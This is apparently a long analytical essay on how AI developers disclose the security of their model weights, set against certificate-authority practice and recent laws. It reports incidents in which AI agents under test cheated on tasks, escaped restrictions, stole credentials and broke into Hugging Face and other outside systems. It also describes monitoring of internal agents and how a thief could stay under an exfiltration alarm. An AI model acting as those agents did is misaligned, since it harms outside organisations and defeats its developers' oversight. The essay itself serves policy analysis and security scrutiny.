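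Firms with good defences have more to write about, and that explains this result more simply than the idea that describing defences puts attackers off. The study compared firms' reports with their later breach records and did not observe whether any attacker had read the reports. The 77% is also hard to interpret without knowing how common breaches were, since a program can score well by always guessing the more common outcome. A firm that never noticed a breach, or kept it quiet, would also count as safe.

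The result is some evidence that describing protective measures does not greatly help attackers. If it did, firms that described them might be expected to suffer more breaches, and they apparently suffered fewer. But statements to investors are usually general, so the study provides little evidence about detailed ones. *Can You See It Coming?* (Binkley, 2021), a dissertation on the same subject, treats the link between firms' risk disclosures and later breaches as accepted in the literature. That link reflects differences between firms and does not show how publication affects them.

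Attackers may now need less information than they did when these studies appeared. PentesterLab (2026), a company that teaches people to test systems by attacking them, argued in a July commentary that AI has made it much easier to turn small pieces of public information into working attacks. Others can study a repair to open source software and reconstruct the flaw, and PentesterLab reports that this is taking less and less time. The commentary's writer had argued a few months earlier that AI gave defenders the edge, and still thought so, but had become more worried about attackers. This is a practitioner's judgement, without measurements. If it is right, a detail that looked harmless in 2015 might be worth withholding now, particularly if it concerns widely used software.

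No study here tested the effect of an organisation publishing a detailed description of its own controls, as CAs do. The case for or against disclosing a particular fact therefore has to rest on how much work that fact would save an attacker.

### Four classes of fact

Suppose an AI developer requires two people to approve any request to copy its weights. It could publish four kinds of fact about this rule, and some would help a thief much more than others.

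| Class of fact | Example | What a thief saves by reading it |
|---|---|---|
| A control exists | Two people must approve each copy | Almost nothing; he would have assumed something similar |
| Its parameters | Twelve people can approve; the developer reviews the list every quarter | Some planning; a better idea of the cost and the odds |
| Its configuration | The approval software's name and version; the twelve people's names; the date of the next review | Weeks or months of reconnaissance, and the risk of being noticed during it |
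| Its current weaknesses | The software will accept two accounts that belong to one person | Nearly all the work of finding a way in |

#### That a control exists

A competent thief expects the usual controls, because lists of them are public. A RAND table of controls for model weights includes encrypting the weights, limiting access to authorised staff, and granting that access by role. RAND adapted its SL3 controls from a catalogue by the US standards agency NIST, which anyone can download. A thief who reads that a developer encrypts its weights learns that the developer follows published advice.

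The statement still helps honest readers, who can't assume that a widely recommended control is in place. It may also deter a thief looking for a careless target.

Defences that work like Swire's camera are one complication. A developer might plant decoy files that look like weights and trigger an alarm when opened. Announcing the decoys would make a thief more careful, though it might also slow him down, because he could no longer trust what he found. Another complication is that a missing answer becomes a clue once every developer reports on the same list. If nine developers state that they require two approvals and the tenth leaves the line blank, a thief may reasonably start with the tenth. The blank is only a hint, and the tenth developer can remove it by adopting the control.

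#### Its parameters

Parameters are the numbers that make a promise precise, such as how many people have access, how often someone reviews the access list and how long the developer keeps its logs. Mozilla wants CAs to state such numbers wherever they reasonably can. The numbers also help a thief estimate how hard a theft would be, and how much they help depends on whether the control prevents theft or only detects it.

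If a developer lets no more than 10 gigabytes a day leave the system where it keeps its weights, a thief would need at least 100 days to copy a one-terabyte (1,000-gigabyte) model. Knowing the limit doesn't let the thief go any faster, so the developer could publish it with little risk.

Now suppose that the system has no limit but sounds an alarm when more than 10 gigabytes leave in a day. A thief who doesn't know the threshold may take 50 gigabytes on the first day and be caught. One who has read it will take nine a day and finish in 111 days without setting off the alarm. The published threshold still slows him down, but the developer loses its chance to catch him. It could instead publish its staff's response times and the fact that it monitors outgoing data, but keep the threshold secret.

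The frequency of a security review falls between these cases. If a developer removes unused accounts every quarter, a thief who gets hold of one at a random time has about 45 days on average before the next review. He can work this out from the published frequency. If the developer also publishes the review date, he can wait until the day after it and have nearly 90 days. Readers need only the frequency to judge the developer's care, so the date should be treated like configuration details.

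Parameters can also be embarrassing. If a developer disclosed that three hundred people can approve a copy of the weights, a thief would learn that he has plenty of people to bribe or deceive. The public also has most reason to want the number when it reveals a weakness like this. The developer has a fair security argument for reducing the number before publishing it, but a much weaker one for never publishing it.

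#### Its configuration

Configuration covers how the developer has built the control: products, versions, network addresses, locations, names and schedules. Publishing these details helps a thief most relative to what an honest reader learns from them. The thief can buy the same software, look up its known flaws and write a convincing email to a named approver, all out of the developer's sight. A reader who wants to know whether two people must approve each copy learns very little more from the version number.

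Mozilla draws a similar line for CAs. It lets them withhold mostly configuration details and weaknesses, along with the secrets themselves.

Some configuration details become public anyway, because job adverts often name the software a company uses and staff list their roles on networking sites. A developer can reasonably consider this before claiming that a fact is sensitive. But publishing scattered details together in one official, accurate document can still help a thief, who would otherwise have to collect and check them.

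#### Its current weaknesses

Details of an unfixed weakness help a thief most, because he can attack without first searching for a way in. The arguments of Kerckhoffs and of Saltzer and Schroeder also give the least support for publishing these details. The details lose most of their value to the thief once the developer fixes the weakness, so the timing of publication matters far more for them than for other kinds of security detail.

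The developer might still be unable to publish everything on the day it repairs a flaw. If the flaw is in a commercial product, other customers may not have fixed it, and the developer would need to coordinate with the manufacturer. If it is in the developer's own system, the repair may be incomplete, or the same mistake may exist elsewhere in the company.

Publishing progress on a large security upgrade can also help an attacker. RAND designed its SL3 controls so that a developer could introduce them in stages over six to 12 months, against 31 attack methods it considers highly feasible. A developer that published a checklist of finished controls would reveal which weaknesses were still open, and some might stay open for most of a year. It could instead give the checklist to an overseer and publish only the date by which it expects to reach SL3. The date would reveal that the work is unfinished,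 but a thief could probably guess that.

Details from different classes can also be much more useful to an attacker together than separately. ISRG's 96-hour deadline for fixing critical vulnerabilities is a parameter and fairly harmless alone. If ISRG also named every product on its systems, a thief who saw a critical flaw announced in one of them would know both that ISRG was exposed and that he might have up to four days to exploit the flaw. A developer can therefore publish its deadline more safely if it withholds the inventory.

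### How signing keys differ from model weights

Precedents from CAs apply to model weights only to the extent that weights are like a CA's private signing keys. The two differ in how organisations use them and in what happens after a theft.

| | CA signing key | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| In use | Stays inside a hardware module, which signs on request | Machines that run the model must load them, often many machines at several sites |
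| Size | A few kilobytes | Up to terabytes for a leading model |
| What a thief needs to exploit it | An ordinary computer, and a way to intercept traffic | Enough computing power to run the model |
| After a theft | Browser makers can stop trusting the key; the CA can make a new one | Nobody can disable or recall the copy |
| Public trace | Forged certificates may appear in public logs | None |

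Saltzer and Schroeder define a protected object as one whose existence is known but whose contents can be reached only through the programs that manage it. A key in a hardware module is very close to this, and so are a chatbot's weights from its customers' point of view. But inside the company the weights are not a protected object, unless the developer has built something comparable to a hardware module, because the machines that produce the answers have to read the weights.

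Certificate Transparency logs can reveal the use of a stolen CA key, but not the theft itself. A thief who forges a certificate for a bank must normally enter it in the logs if he wants Chrome to accept it, and the bank can find it there. If he copies the key and waits, nothing appears in the logs, but the key has little value to him until he uses it. Stolen weights can be useful from the first day on a private computer, without leaving any public record.

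#### Differences that argue for less disclosure

The strongest argument for disclosing less about weight security than about key security is that nobody can undo a theft of weights. Kerckhoffs accepted that an enemy might capture a cipher system because the correspondents could change the key. A developer can train a new model, but the thief can keep using the old one.

This also weakens the usual argument for openness, that defenders learn from attacks and improve their systems over time. Those improvements may protect the next model, but they come too late for the one that was stolen. For each set of weights, only the first successful attack matters, and Swire thought secrecy was most useful in that situation.

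Weights are also exposed in more places than a CA's root keys. A CA can keep its root keys offline in a couple of guarded rooms. A developer serving millions of users has to keep copies of its weights on running machines, perhaps in other companies' data centres, and give its researchers some access. More machines and more people mean more configuration, and a greater chance that some of it is wrong on any given day. A detailed description of such a system would probably help a thief more than a similar description of a CA's key room.

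These concerns apply mainly to configuration and current weaknesses. They give AI developers a reason to disclose less about such details than CAs do, and to wait longer after a lapse before publishing technical details. They are a much weaker reason to withhold the fact that a control exists, or parameters that work whether or not a thief knows them.

#### Differences that argue for more disclosure

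Outsiders can examine a CA's certificates without its cooperation, but weights leave no comparable public record, which is a reason for developers to disclose more. If a developer doesn't say who can access its weights, researchers can't find out from another source, so they have to rely more on the developer's statements and its auditors' reports than they would with a CA.

Stolen weights can't be recalled, which also makes information published before a theft more valuable. After a CA loses a key, browser makers can still protect people, so a good incident report is useful even if the earlier practice statement was poor. After weights are stolen, outsiders can do little except prepare for misuse. Governments, customers and the public can influence the outcome only beforehand, by finding out that protection is weak and pressing the developer to improve it.

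An employee could carry a signing key out of the building on a scrap of paper, but copying terabytes of model weights takes time and shows up on a monitored network. AI developers can therefore rely more than certificate authorities on hard limits to how fast data can leave, and these limits are among the safest details to publish.

Finally, developers' commercial reasons for secrecy are easy to confuse with security reasons. Swire separated the two in a later article, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*. An organisation may hide a fact because attackers could use it, or because secrecy gives it a market advantage, as with a trade secret. Details of how a developer arranges its computers may be valuable to both rivals and thieves. A weak approval rule is not valuable to rivals, but it is embarrassing, and a developer could hide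 it by saying that it can't discuss security. Since outsiders can't see the developer's motive, a developer that withholds a fact on security grounds should at least be able to say what kind of attacker would gain from it and what work it would save them.

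## What do AI developers publish about who can reach their weights?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published information on how they protect their model weights. Most of it describes types of control or the kinds of attacker the developer hopes to stop. None of the documents discussed here gives the number of people who can reach the weights. Anthropic goes into the most detail, and parts of its account resemble a certification practice statement closely enough that readers could test them sentence by sentence.

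### Anthropic's ten controls

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes the security of models that need "ASL-3" protections, a level on Anthropic's own scale that differs from RAND's SL3. At the time, these models included Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 but not the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic aims to protect their weights against most attackers who don't work for a state, such as criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. The report lists ten "notable" controls, paraphrased below along with what a reviewer would still need to know.

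| Control | What Anthropic states | What a reviewer would still have to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | Network restrictions slow transfers out of sensitive environments | The rate, and whether it is a hard limit or an alarm |
| Two-person approval | A second employee must approve requests for access to weights | How many people can approve, and how long access lasts |
| Approved software | Only pre-approved software can run on employees' devices | Who approves it |
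| Hardware security keys | Staff log in with physical keys that don't work on fake login pages | Whether every account needs one |
| Approved devices | Only approved, company-managed devices can log in to systems containing weights | How many devices qualify |
| Storage restrictions | Technical controls stop anyone writing weights to storage outside the security perimeter | What the perimeter includes |
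| Short sessions | Privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour | How many people hold such accounts |
| Network segmentation | Barriers separate environments of different sensitivity | Which environments hold weights |
| Central monitoring | Automated systems search pooled logs for suspicious patterns | How fast staff respond, and how long the logs last |
| Approved networks | Sensitive systems reject requests from unapproved locations, even with valid credentials | Whether suppliers' networks count as approved |

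Mozilla asks certificate authorities for commitments that are explicit, bounded and verifiable, and several of the AI developers' statements are fairly explicit and verifiable. Anthropic writes that "only explicitly approved Anthropic-managed devices can authenticate to systems containing model weights". An auditor could disprove this by logging in to such a system from a personal laptop. The rule about approved software is just as firm.

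Few of the ten have a stated numerical limit. Only the hourly login has a time limit, and only the two-person rule specifies a number of people. Anthropic says that its limits on outgoing data make a theft of several terabytes slower and easier to detect, but it gives no rate. It could safely publish a hard limit, but its mention of detection suggests that the rate is partly an alarm threshold, which it has good reason to keep private. It could still disclose whether the rate is a hard limit, an alarm threshold or both.

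The surrounding text is looser. Anthropic writes that the programme "attempts to implement" layered defences, and that it has "attempted to broadly align" with SOC 2 Type 2, an auditor's report on how controls worked over a period, and with two international management standards. The second claim is very hard to disprove, and Mozilla would probably treat it in a CPS the way it treats "strong security controls".

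Because the list covers only notable controls, a reader can't tell whether Anthropic lacks a control or just didn't list it. Anthropic plans for six categories of attack, including physical attacks, but none of the ten controls it lists is a lock, a guard or a camera, though it very likely has all three. The common outline for practice statements would have required Anthropic to describe them or write "No Stipulation" under the heading for physical controls.

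When Anthropic first activated ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it announced more than 100 security controls and singled out two-person approval, approved software and limits on outgoing data. All three also appear on the 2026 list, so readers can confirm that Anthropic still claims to use them. The total is less informative, because one organisation may count as one control what another counts as five.

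#### Much more detail about AI agents

People are only part of the question, since programs can have access to weights too. Anthropic's staff use Claude to write and run code inside the company, and one of the dangers that Anthropic assesses in the February report is a model copying its own weights out. On the monitoring of these AI agents, Anthropic is far more precise than on the weights themselves:

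- For more than 90% of employees, a second AI model checks at least 10% of the code edits and commands that Claude makes.
- It raises about 10,000 alerts a week. Other models filter and summarise these, and a researcher reviews the summaries and about 20 full transcripts.
- In one test on 187 simulated attacks, the checking model caught 91%.

Anthropic also discloses weaknesses it has not fixed. It writes that most users let Claude make code changes and run simple commands without asking, and that human review of the remaining commands appears weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant. Unfixed weaknesses are normally the facts that help an attacker most, but Anthropic evidently decided that readers needed them to judge the risk of sabotage. This makes it harder to accept that a figure such as the frequency of access reviews is too sensitive to publish, although a human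 thief and a misbehaving model would exploit different things.

### Which insiders the protections exclude

The attackers Anthropic excludes from the scope of ASL-3 include state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with state-scale resources, and some insiders. The February report defines these insiders in two ways. Its appendix on protection levels excludes "sophisticated insiders, or insiders who have persistent access to systems that process model weights". A footnote to its appendix on weight security defines sophisticated insiders as people who have persistent access to those systems or can request access for a limited time.

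The difference could involve a lot of people. Suppose an engineer has no standing access but can ask for an afternoon's access to fix a fault. Under the footnote she is a sophisticated insider, and Anthropic does not claim that its protections would stop her from stealing the weights. Under the other wording she may well be someone the protections are supposed to stop. The controls, including the need for a second employee's approval, apply to her either way. The wording affects only whether Anthropic has promised that they are enough to stop her.

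Neither definition specifies whether an insider must work for Anthropic. Customers can use Claude through cloud services run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The February report lists these services for each major model but doesn't state whether anyone at those companies could reach the weights. If such people exist and count as insiders with persistent access, the exclusion covers employees of companies that develop their own AI models. If they don't count as insiders, the protections are supposed to work against them. A CPS that left this open would probably fail Mozilla's reviewer test, because the reviewer could not work out whom the commitment covers without contacting the company.

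#### How the 2025 change came to light

Anthropic began excluding these insiders in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out what safeguards more capable models need. That version took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4 had ASL-3 protections. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, drew attention to the change the day after the announcement. He welcomed the protections but objected that Anthropic had quietly weakened the security requirement at the last minute in order to meet it.

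Public version history worked reasonably well here. Anthropic keeps superseded versions of the policy online and includes a change log, so anyone could check Greenblatt's complaint against the text. An outsider found the change within about ten days, but it took a specialist who was already paying attention, and the discovery came too late to influence the decision.

The episode also shows a limit of version history that CAs mostly don't face. A CA can rewrite its own practice statement, but the statement must still meet the Baseline Requirements, which the CA doesn't control. Anthropic wrote both the standard and the statement that it had met the standard. A change log can reveal a weakened standard, but nobody outside the company has the power to reject the change.

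Earlier editions of Anthropic's policy included specific lists of required controls, which Anthropic now calls "overly rigid". Version 3, the edition behind the February report, keeps the levels but drops some of that detail. It applies to every model the report covers, including those released under older editions. So the ten controls describe what Anthropic does now, and it has not promised to keep that list.

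### Redactions and outside readers

Anthropic marks its redactions. In the February report it removed one entire appendix, including the title, and some text attached to the two-person rule. Footnotes give "public safety considerations" as the reason for both. Marking redactions is better than making them silently, because readers know that something is missing and can ask about it. But readers can't tell from that phrase what kind of information Anthropic took out, and they can't even tell the subject of the missing appendix.

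At least one outside organisation has read some of the material that an AI developer redacted from a public report. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automating AI research. METR reports in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it had a version containing five passages absent from the public one, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. It also tries to indicate where non-public evidence shaped its conclusions.

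This is a partial counterpart to Mozilla's right to read a CA's detailed controls report, because an outside reader sees more than the public and reports back in general terms. But METR was reviewing the part of the developer's report about automated research, so its review isn't a check on weight security. METR also has no power comparable to removing a CA from a root store.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has a section on "redaction scope and transparency" among the changes to the company's policy since the previous report. The report also covers weight security under "blocking interventions", alongside measures such as confining models during training and testing.

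The latest public claims came in an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 30 November 2026. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve the safeguards around its weights. The company has also set up "highly restricted" groups of computers for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

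The figure of 18,000 doesn't show how many of the faults were serious, and a reader can't compare it with the number still open. Amodei said the scale was typical of what AI tools were finding across the industry, which may be true but doesn't answer either question. Mozilla would ask a CA to replace "highly restricted" with a rule, for instance that only named staff on company premises can log in. Amodei also proposed giving outside evaluators access like an employee's, and they could then check whether the restrictions are real.

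### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

OpenAI's most specific account is a 2024 post about its research infrastructure. In it, OpenAI stated that several people must approve access to the storage holding research model weights, that this storage is not directly exposed to the internet, and that the research environment can send data only to approved destinations. These statements are explicit, and an auditor could check them.

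The post also named some of the products involved, including Microsoft's service for managing staff identities. Such configuration details are useful mainly to attackers, but the post left out information that would help honest readers, such as how many people can approve access. OpenAI may have considered the names harmless because its partnership with Microsoft was already public.

The larger problem with the post is its age. A CA must review its practice statement every year, but nobody has to review a blog post, so a reader in late 2026 can't tell whether the 2024 description is still true. The system cards that OpenAI has since published with new models are more current but more general. The GPT-5 card, from August 2025, refers to a combination of access control, infrastructure security, limits on outgoing data and monitoring.

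The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes the security OpenAI wants in place for models that reach a "High" level of dangerous capability, including giving people only the access they need and having independent parties audit the controls. This is mostly a statement of requirements, so it is closer to a certificate policy than to a CPS.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is even more clearly a policy. The September 2025 edition recommends a level of protection on RAND's scale for each dangerous capability that a model might reach, with more protection for models that could greatly speed up AI research than for models that could help with cyberattacks. Outsiders can look up these levels to see what protection Google DeepMind considers suitable, which is more than most developers offer. But the recommendations don't state whether Google DeepMind has reached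 those levels, so an auditor comparing the framework with Google's actual systems would find few claims in it that could be false.

Meta has released the weights of many of its models, so the question applies only to those it hasn't released. Under its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta commits to stop developing any model whose risks it judges critical, limit access to a small number of experts, and protect the model against theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. Meta doesn't specify how many experts would have access, and the commercial qualification would allow it to decide that better security cost too much.

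xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took the opposite approach in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025. It claimed outright that its security is sufficient to prevent a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models. The claim is explicit about the attacker and is written in the present tense, so a successful theft by a criminal gang would refute it. Short of a theft, though, an auditor would have trouble testing it, because xAI says so little about how it achieves this. Anthropic's ten controls are individually more modest and a good deal more informative.

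### What the law requires developers to publish

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires some AI developers to publish a framework describing their approach to several subjects, including cybersecurity practices for securing unreleased model weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by internal or external parties. This and the law's other main publication duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations.

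Because of the phrase "internal or external," a developer's published account has to address insiders, even if the developer decides that its protections won't stop some of them. "Unreleased" is less clear. It most naturally covers any weights the developer has not made available for download, including those of a chatbot that millions of people use. But a developer might argue that it covers only models that haven't launched, which would exclude the weights most worth stealing at any given time.

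California's SB 53 requires a description but sets no minimum standard for the security itself or for how detailed the description must be. It has no equivalent of Mozilla's technically competent reviewer. Its strongest provisions cover false statements and changes to the framework. A large developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about how it implements its framework, although the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If SB 53 had applied in May 2025, Anthropic would probably have had to explain its exclusion of insiders, assuming it made that change in the framework the law requires. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

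SB 53's rule on redactions differs in several ways from Mozilla's rule on what a CA may withhold:

| | SB 53 | Mozilla's policy for CAs |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for withholding | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, or compliance with other law | Disclosure would reasonably be expected to materially increase risk to the CA's systems or facilities |
| Test | The redaction must be necessary to protect one of these | The risk must be material |
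| What readers must still get | The character of the redaction and its justification, as far as the reasons for secrecy permit | Enough to understand the commitments and judge whether the CA conforms to the rules |
| What happens to the withheld text | The developer keeps it for five years | Mozilla can ask for a separate, confidential controls report |

The trade secrets ground is the most important difference because it lets a developer redact for commercial reasons as well as for security. But California requires the developer to describe the kind of material it removed. If that rule governed Anthropic's risk report, "public safety considerations" would count as a justification for omitting the appendix but wouldn't describe what kind of material it contains. The five-year rule doesn't require the developer to give the text to an overseer, but an investigator would know that it exists.

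New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature amended it to follow California's approach closely, so it will probably add a second enforcer rather than much new information about weights. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits, which California doesn't require. Audits matter particularly for weight access because outsiders can't check any of the ten controls on Anthropic's list and would have to rely on someone who can.

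In the European Union, developers give more of the detail to a regulator. The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and their physical infrastructure. Developers can sign the accompanying Code of Practice to show that they comply. Signatories must state which attackers, including insiders, their security should withstand, and must give their safety and security framework and their reports on each model to the European Commission's AI Office. They have to publish only summaries, and only to the extent necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove anything that would undermine security or reveal sensitive commercial information. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined.

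The EU's arrangement resembles the division between a CA's public documents and the reports that Mozilla reads in confidence, but less is public. Browser makers started with a public practice statement and later added a confidential report, whereas the EU started with confidential reports, and the public gets a summary only under certain conditions.

### The December 2026 account of security reviews

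On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had found OpenAI and Anthropic vulnerable to Chinese and other state-backed hackers. Two people familiar with the matter placed the companies at or just below level 3 of RAND's five security levels, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, a Reuters story in Daily Sabah. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately responded to its request for comment.

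*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) also reports Anthropic's objection that RAND conducted the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. This account is second-hand, but the objection matters a lot if accurate. RAND lists 262 controls for SL3, and Anthropic has publicly described ten notable ones. Without inside information, assessors would have had to infer most of the rest, so "just below level 3" might partly mean that they saw no evidence of certain controls. On the other hand, RAND wrote the scale, and its researchers may have had help from people who knew the companies well.

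Brianna Rosen, a former US National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", well below what is needed to defend against a state as capable as China.

A careful reader could have reached much the same conclusion about Anthropic ten months earlier. RAND designed SL3 to withstand organised cybercrime and insider threats. In February, Anthropic wrote that its protections covered criminals and unsophisticated insiders, but not sophisticated insiders or state attackers with novel techniques. That covers most of SL3, with a gap around insiders, and makes no claim to SL4. Faisal reports that Anthropic repeated these exclusions in August and conceded that it did not yet protect models at or above the level of Claude Opus 4 well enough. It added that no leading developer met the bar. The Financial Times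 account therefore mostly confirmed what Anthropic had published, although few readers would have translated it into RAND's terms.

The account revealed more about OpenAI. The 2024 post, the GPT-5 system card and the April 2025 framework describe kinds of control but don't place OpenAI on RAND's scale, so a reader could not have told from them whether the company was at SL2 or SL4. Anthropic had done better by naming the attackers it did not expect to stop.

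Commercial pressure may explain some of the vagueness. UDN's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭大陸駭客入侵風險高*, a Chinese-language summary of the Financial Times article, lists measures for reaching higher levels, including cutting systems off from outside networks, tightly controlling global supply chains and restricting staff access. All of these slow development, and Rosen said the economic cost was real. A company that published its level would invite pressure to pay that cost. Faisal reports that Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thought the companies could do much more and the government should require it.

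A public audit statement like the ones CAs publish would have prevented most of the argument over access. It has to name the auditor, the systems examined and the period covered, so a CA could hardly claim afterwards that the auditor had no inside access. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the public has a rating from two unnamed people and a company's objection to how the assessors worked, and no published document to check either against.

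## What do AI developers disclose when their security fails?

AI developers publish much fuller accounts of their security failures than they did in 2023, but in three of the four cases below someone else disclosed the failure first. None of the four involved a confirmed theft of model weights. The clearest public examples of such theft are still the two leaks RAND counted, from Meta and Mistral.

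In the two cases closest to weight theft, people reached a developer's secrets or its restricted model without permission. A hacker got into OpenAI's staff messaging system in early 2023, and in April 2026 a small group used Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had opened only to selected testers. In the other two, AI agents got into other organisations' computers during security tests. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had also broken into outside systems.

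The table sets the four disclosures against the main fields in a CA's incident report.

| | OpenAI's messaging system | Mythos Preview | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the intruders reached | Staff discussions of model design | Use of a restricted model | Hugging Face, accounts on other services, OpenAI's research systems | Outside organisations' systems |
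| Date of event | Early 2023 | April 2026 | Mainly 8 to 19 July 2026, with precursors from April | From January 2026 |
| Date of discovery | Unknown; staff heard in April 2023 | Unknown | Alert on 19 July; link to Hugging Face on 20 July | 24 July for three incidents; a fourth later |
| First public word | New York Times, July 2024 | Bloomberg, 21 April | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI, 21 July | Anthropic, 30 July |
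| Timeline | None from OpenAI | None in Anthropic's first statement | Often to the minute | Exact for the response, sparse for the events |
| Root cause | None from OpenAI | None in the first statement | Model behaviour, missing safeguards, poor escalation | Open internet connection; later, model behaviour too |
| Admitted luck | None | None | No separate entry | One model's decision to stop |
| Dated action items | None | None | Many actions, few dates | Many actions, few dates |
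| Outside review | None known | None known | METR and Redwood, for part of it | METR, by agreement |

### Two cases the press revealed

The New York Times learned of the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI from two people familiar with it. According to The Star's syndicated copy of the article, *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), the hacker took details from a forum where employees discussed new technology but did not get into the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its models. Executives told staff at a meeting in April 2023 but kept the news from the public because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners. They thought the hacker was acting privately, with no known link to a foreign state, so they saw no threat to national security and did not inform the FBI.

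Their reasons may have been sound, but the public could not question them for more than a year. Some people inside the company did question them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a manager at OpenAI, wrote to the board after the breach, arguing that the company was doing too little to stop foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later dismissed him. He called the dismissal politically motivated, and the company denied that his concerns had led to it.

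If a CA had a breach like OpenAI's, Mozilla would expect it to ask whether the intruder could have moved from the messaging system to more sensitive ones. For OpenAI, the equivalent question is whether the hacker could have reached the weights. The only public information is that two unnamed people said the hacker did not reach them. Ordinary breach-notification laws would not have helped the public learn more, because they mainly protect personal information.

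The unauthorised access to Mythos Preview became public much faster. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Bloomberg reported on 21 April that a group had gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model's limited release and had used it regularly since, though reportedly not for cyberattacks. Bloomberg had seen screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic replied that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments", but did not confirm the rest of the story.

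The group used the model, but neither SiliconANGLE nor Fortune (2026) describes anyone copying its weights. The case is still relevant to weight access because Fortune, citing Bloomberg, reported that one member of the group worked for a contractor to Anthropic. Anthropic had not specified in its risk report two months earlier whether its definition of an insider covered suppliers' staff.

Anthropic did not say in its statement whether it had contained the problem. CAs must disclose this even in a preliminary report. The omission mattered because Bloomberg reported that the group still had access.

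### OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that an AI agent had compromised its systems. Neither company yet knew that the agent was OpenAI's, and OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer. On 19 July an internal alert led OpenAI to investigate its own tests. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen credentials that OpenAI had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while responding to the attack. Willison (2026) called this his favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

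The first statement by OpenAI (2026) appeared on 21 July, well within the 72 hours a CA would have had from 20 July. A CA's clock starts when it becomes aware of a lapse, though, and OpenAI had earlier warnings:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a security test and advised that the test need not stop.
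- On 5 July staff found that somebody had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. They took the service offline and rebuilt it, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

A CA that found such a break-in on 5 July would probably have had to send Mozilla a confidential notice by 6 July, five days before the agents began to compromise Hugging Face's systems. The notice might not have prevented the attack, since the managers handling the July incident did not yet understand that agents were cooperating. But an overseer could at least have asked whether it was safe to restart the tests.

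OpenAI disclosed these missed warnings itself, and this disclosure is among the most useful parts of its account. Its technical report is slightly more forgiving, saying that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary OpenAI published the same day, says they "should have".

#### Updates and corrections

OpenAI added dated updates above its first statement and left the original text in place, so readers can see what changed. The original described one of the models involved as "pre-release". On 28 July OpenAI said the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. In the same update, it disclosed that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services.

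On 5 August OpenAI staff gave a detailed account at Black Hat, a security conference, and Willison wrote a timeline from the video of the talk. OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August, 36 days after its first statement. CCADB gives a CA 14 days to publish a full report, which would have made it due on 4 August. OpenAI's investigation was unusually complex, and an extension would have been reasonable, but a CA would have had to keep answering questions in public in the meantime.

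The report's timeline is as good as the ones Mozilla recommends to CAs. It runs from 20 April, when an agent first wrote a file to an internal service, to the clean-up on 20 July, and most entries are timed to the minute. The summary also gives causes at several levels. The models had learned to cheat on tasks and to keep trying when a task seemed impossible, OpenAI had not applied its usual safeguards to these tests, and staff had not passed on warnings.

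The action items would need more work to satisfy CCADB. Some set clear limits: OpenAI wants its systems to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and wants staff to pause the work if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes of a severe alert. But much of the plan consists of things OpenAI "is developing" or "will identify", and the sections on monitoring, alignment and incident response give no due dates. Without due dates, outsiders can't tell when a promise is overdue. Browser makers stopped trusting Entrust because it broke promises of this kind.

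Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found OpenAI's report notably less technical than Hugging Face's, which included code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI also left out the instructions its researchers had given the agents, and did not respond when she asked about them. Those instructions could help readers judge the root cause and seem unlikely to help a thief.

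#### What OpenAI disclosed about weights

OpenAI's summary describes no theft of weights, but the technical report explains how the company restricted access to some of them. By 23 July OpenAI had locked down the weights of the family of research models behind the incident. On 29 July it found and shut down one more checkpoint (a saved version of a model). It moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, removed copies from their original research locations and began changing their encryption keys.

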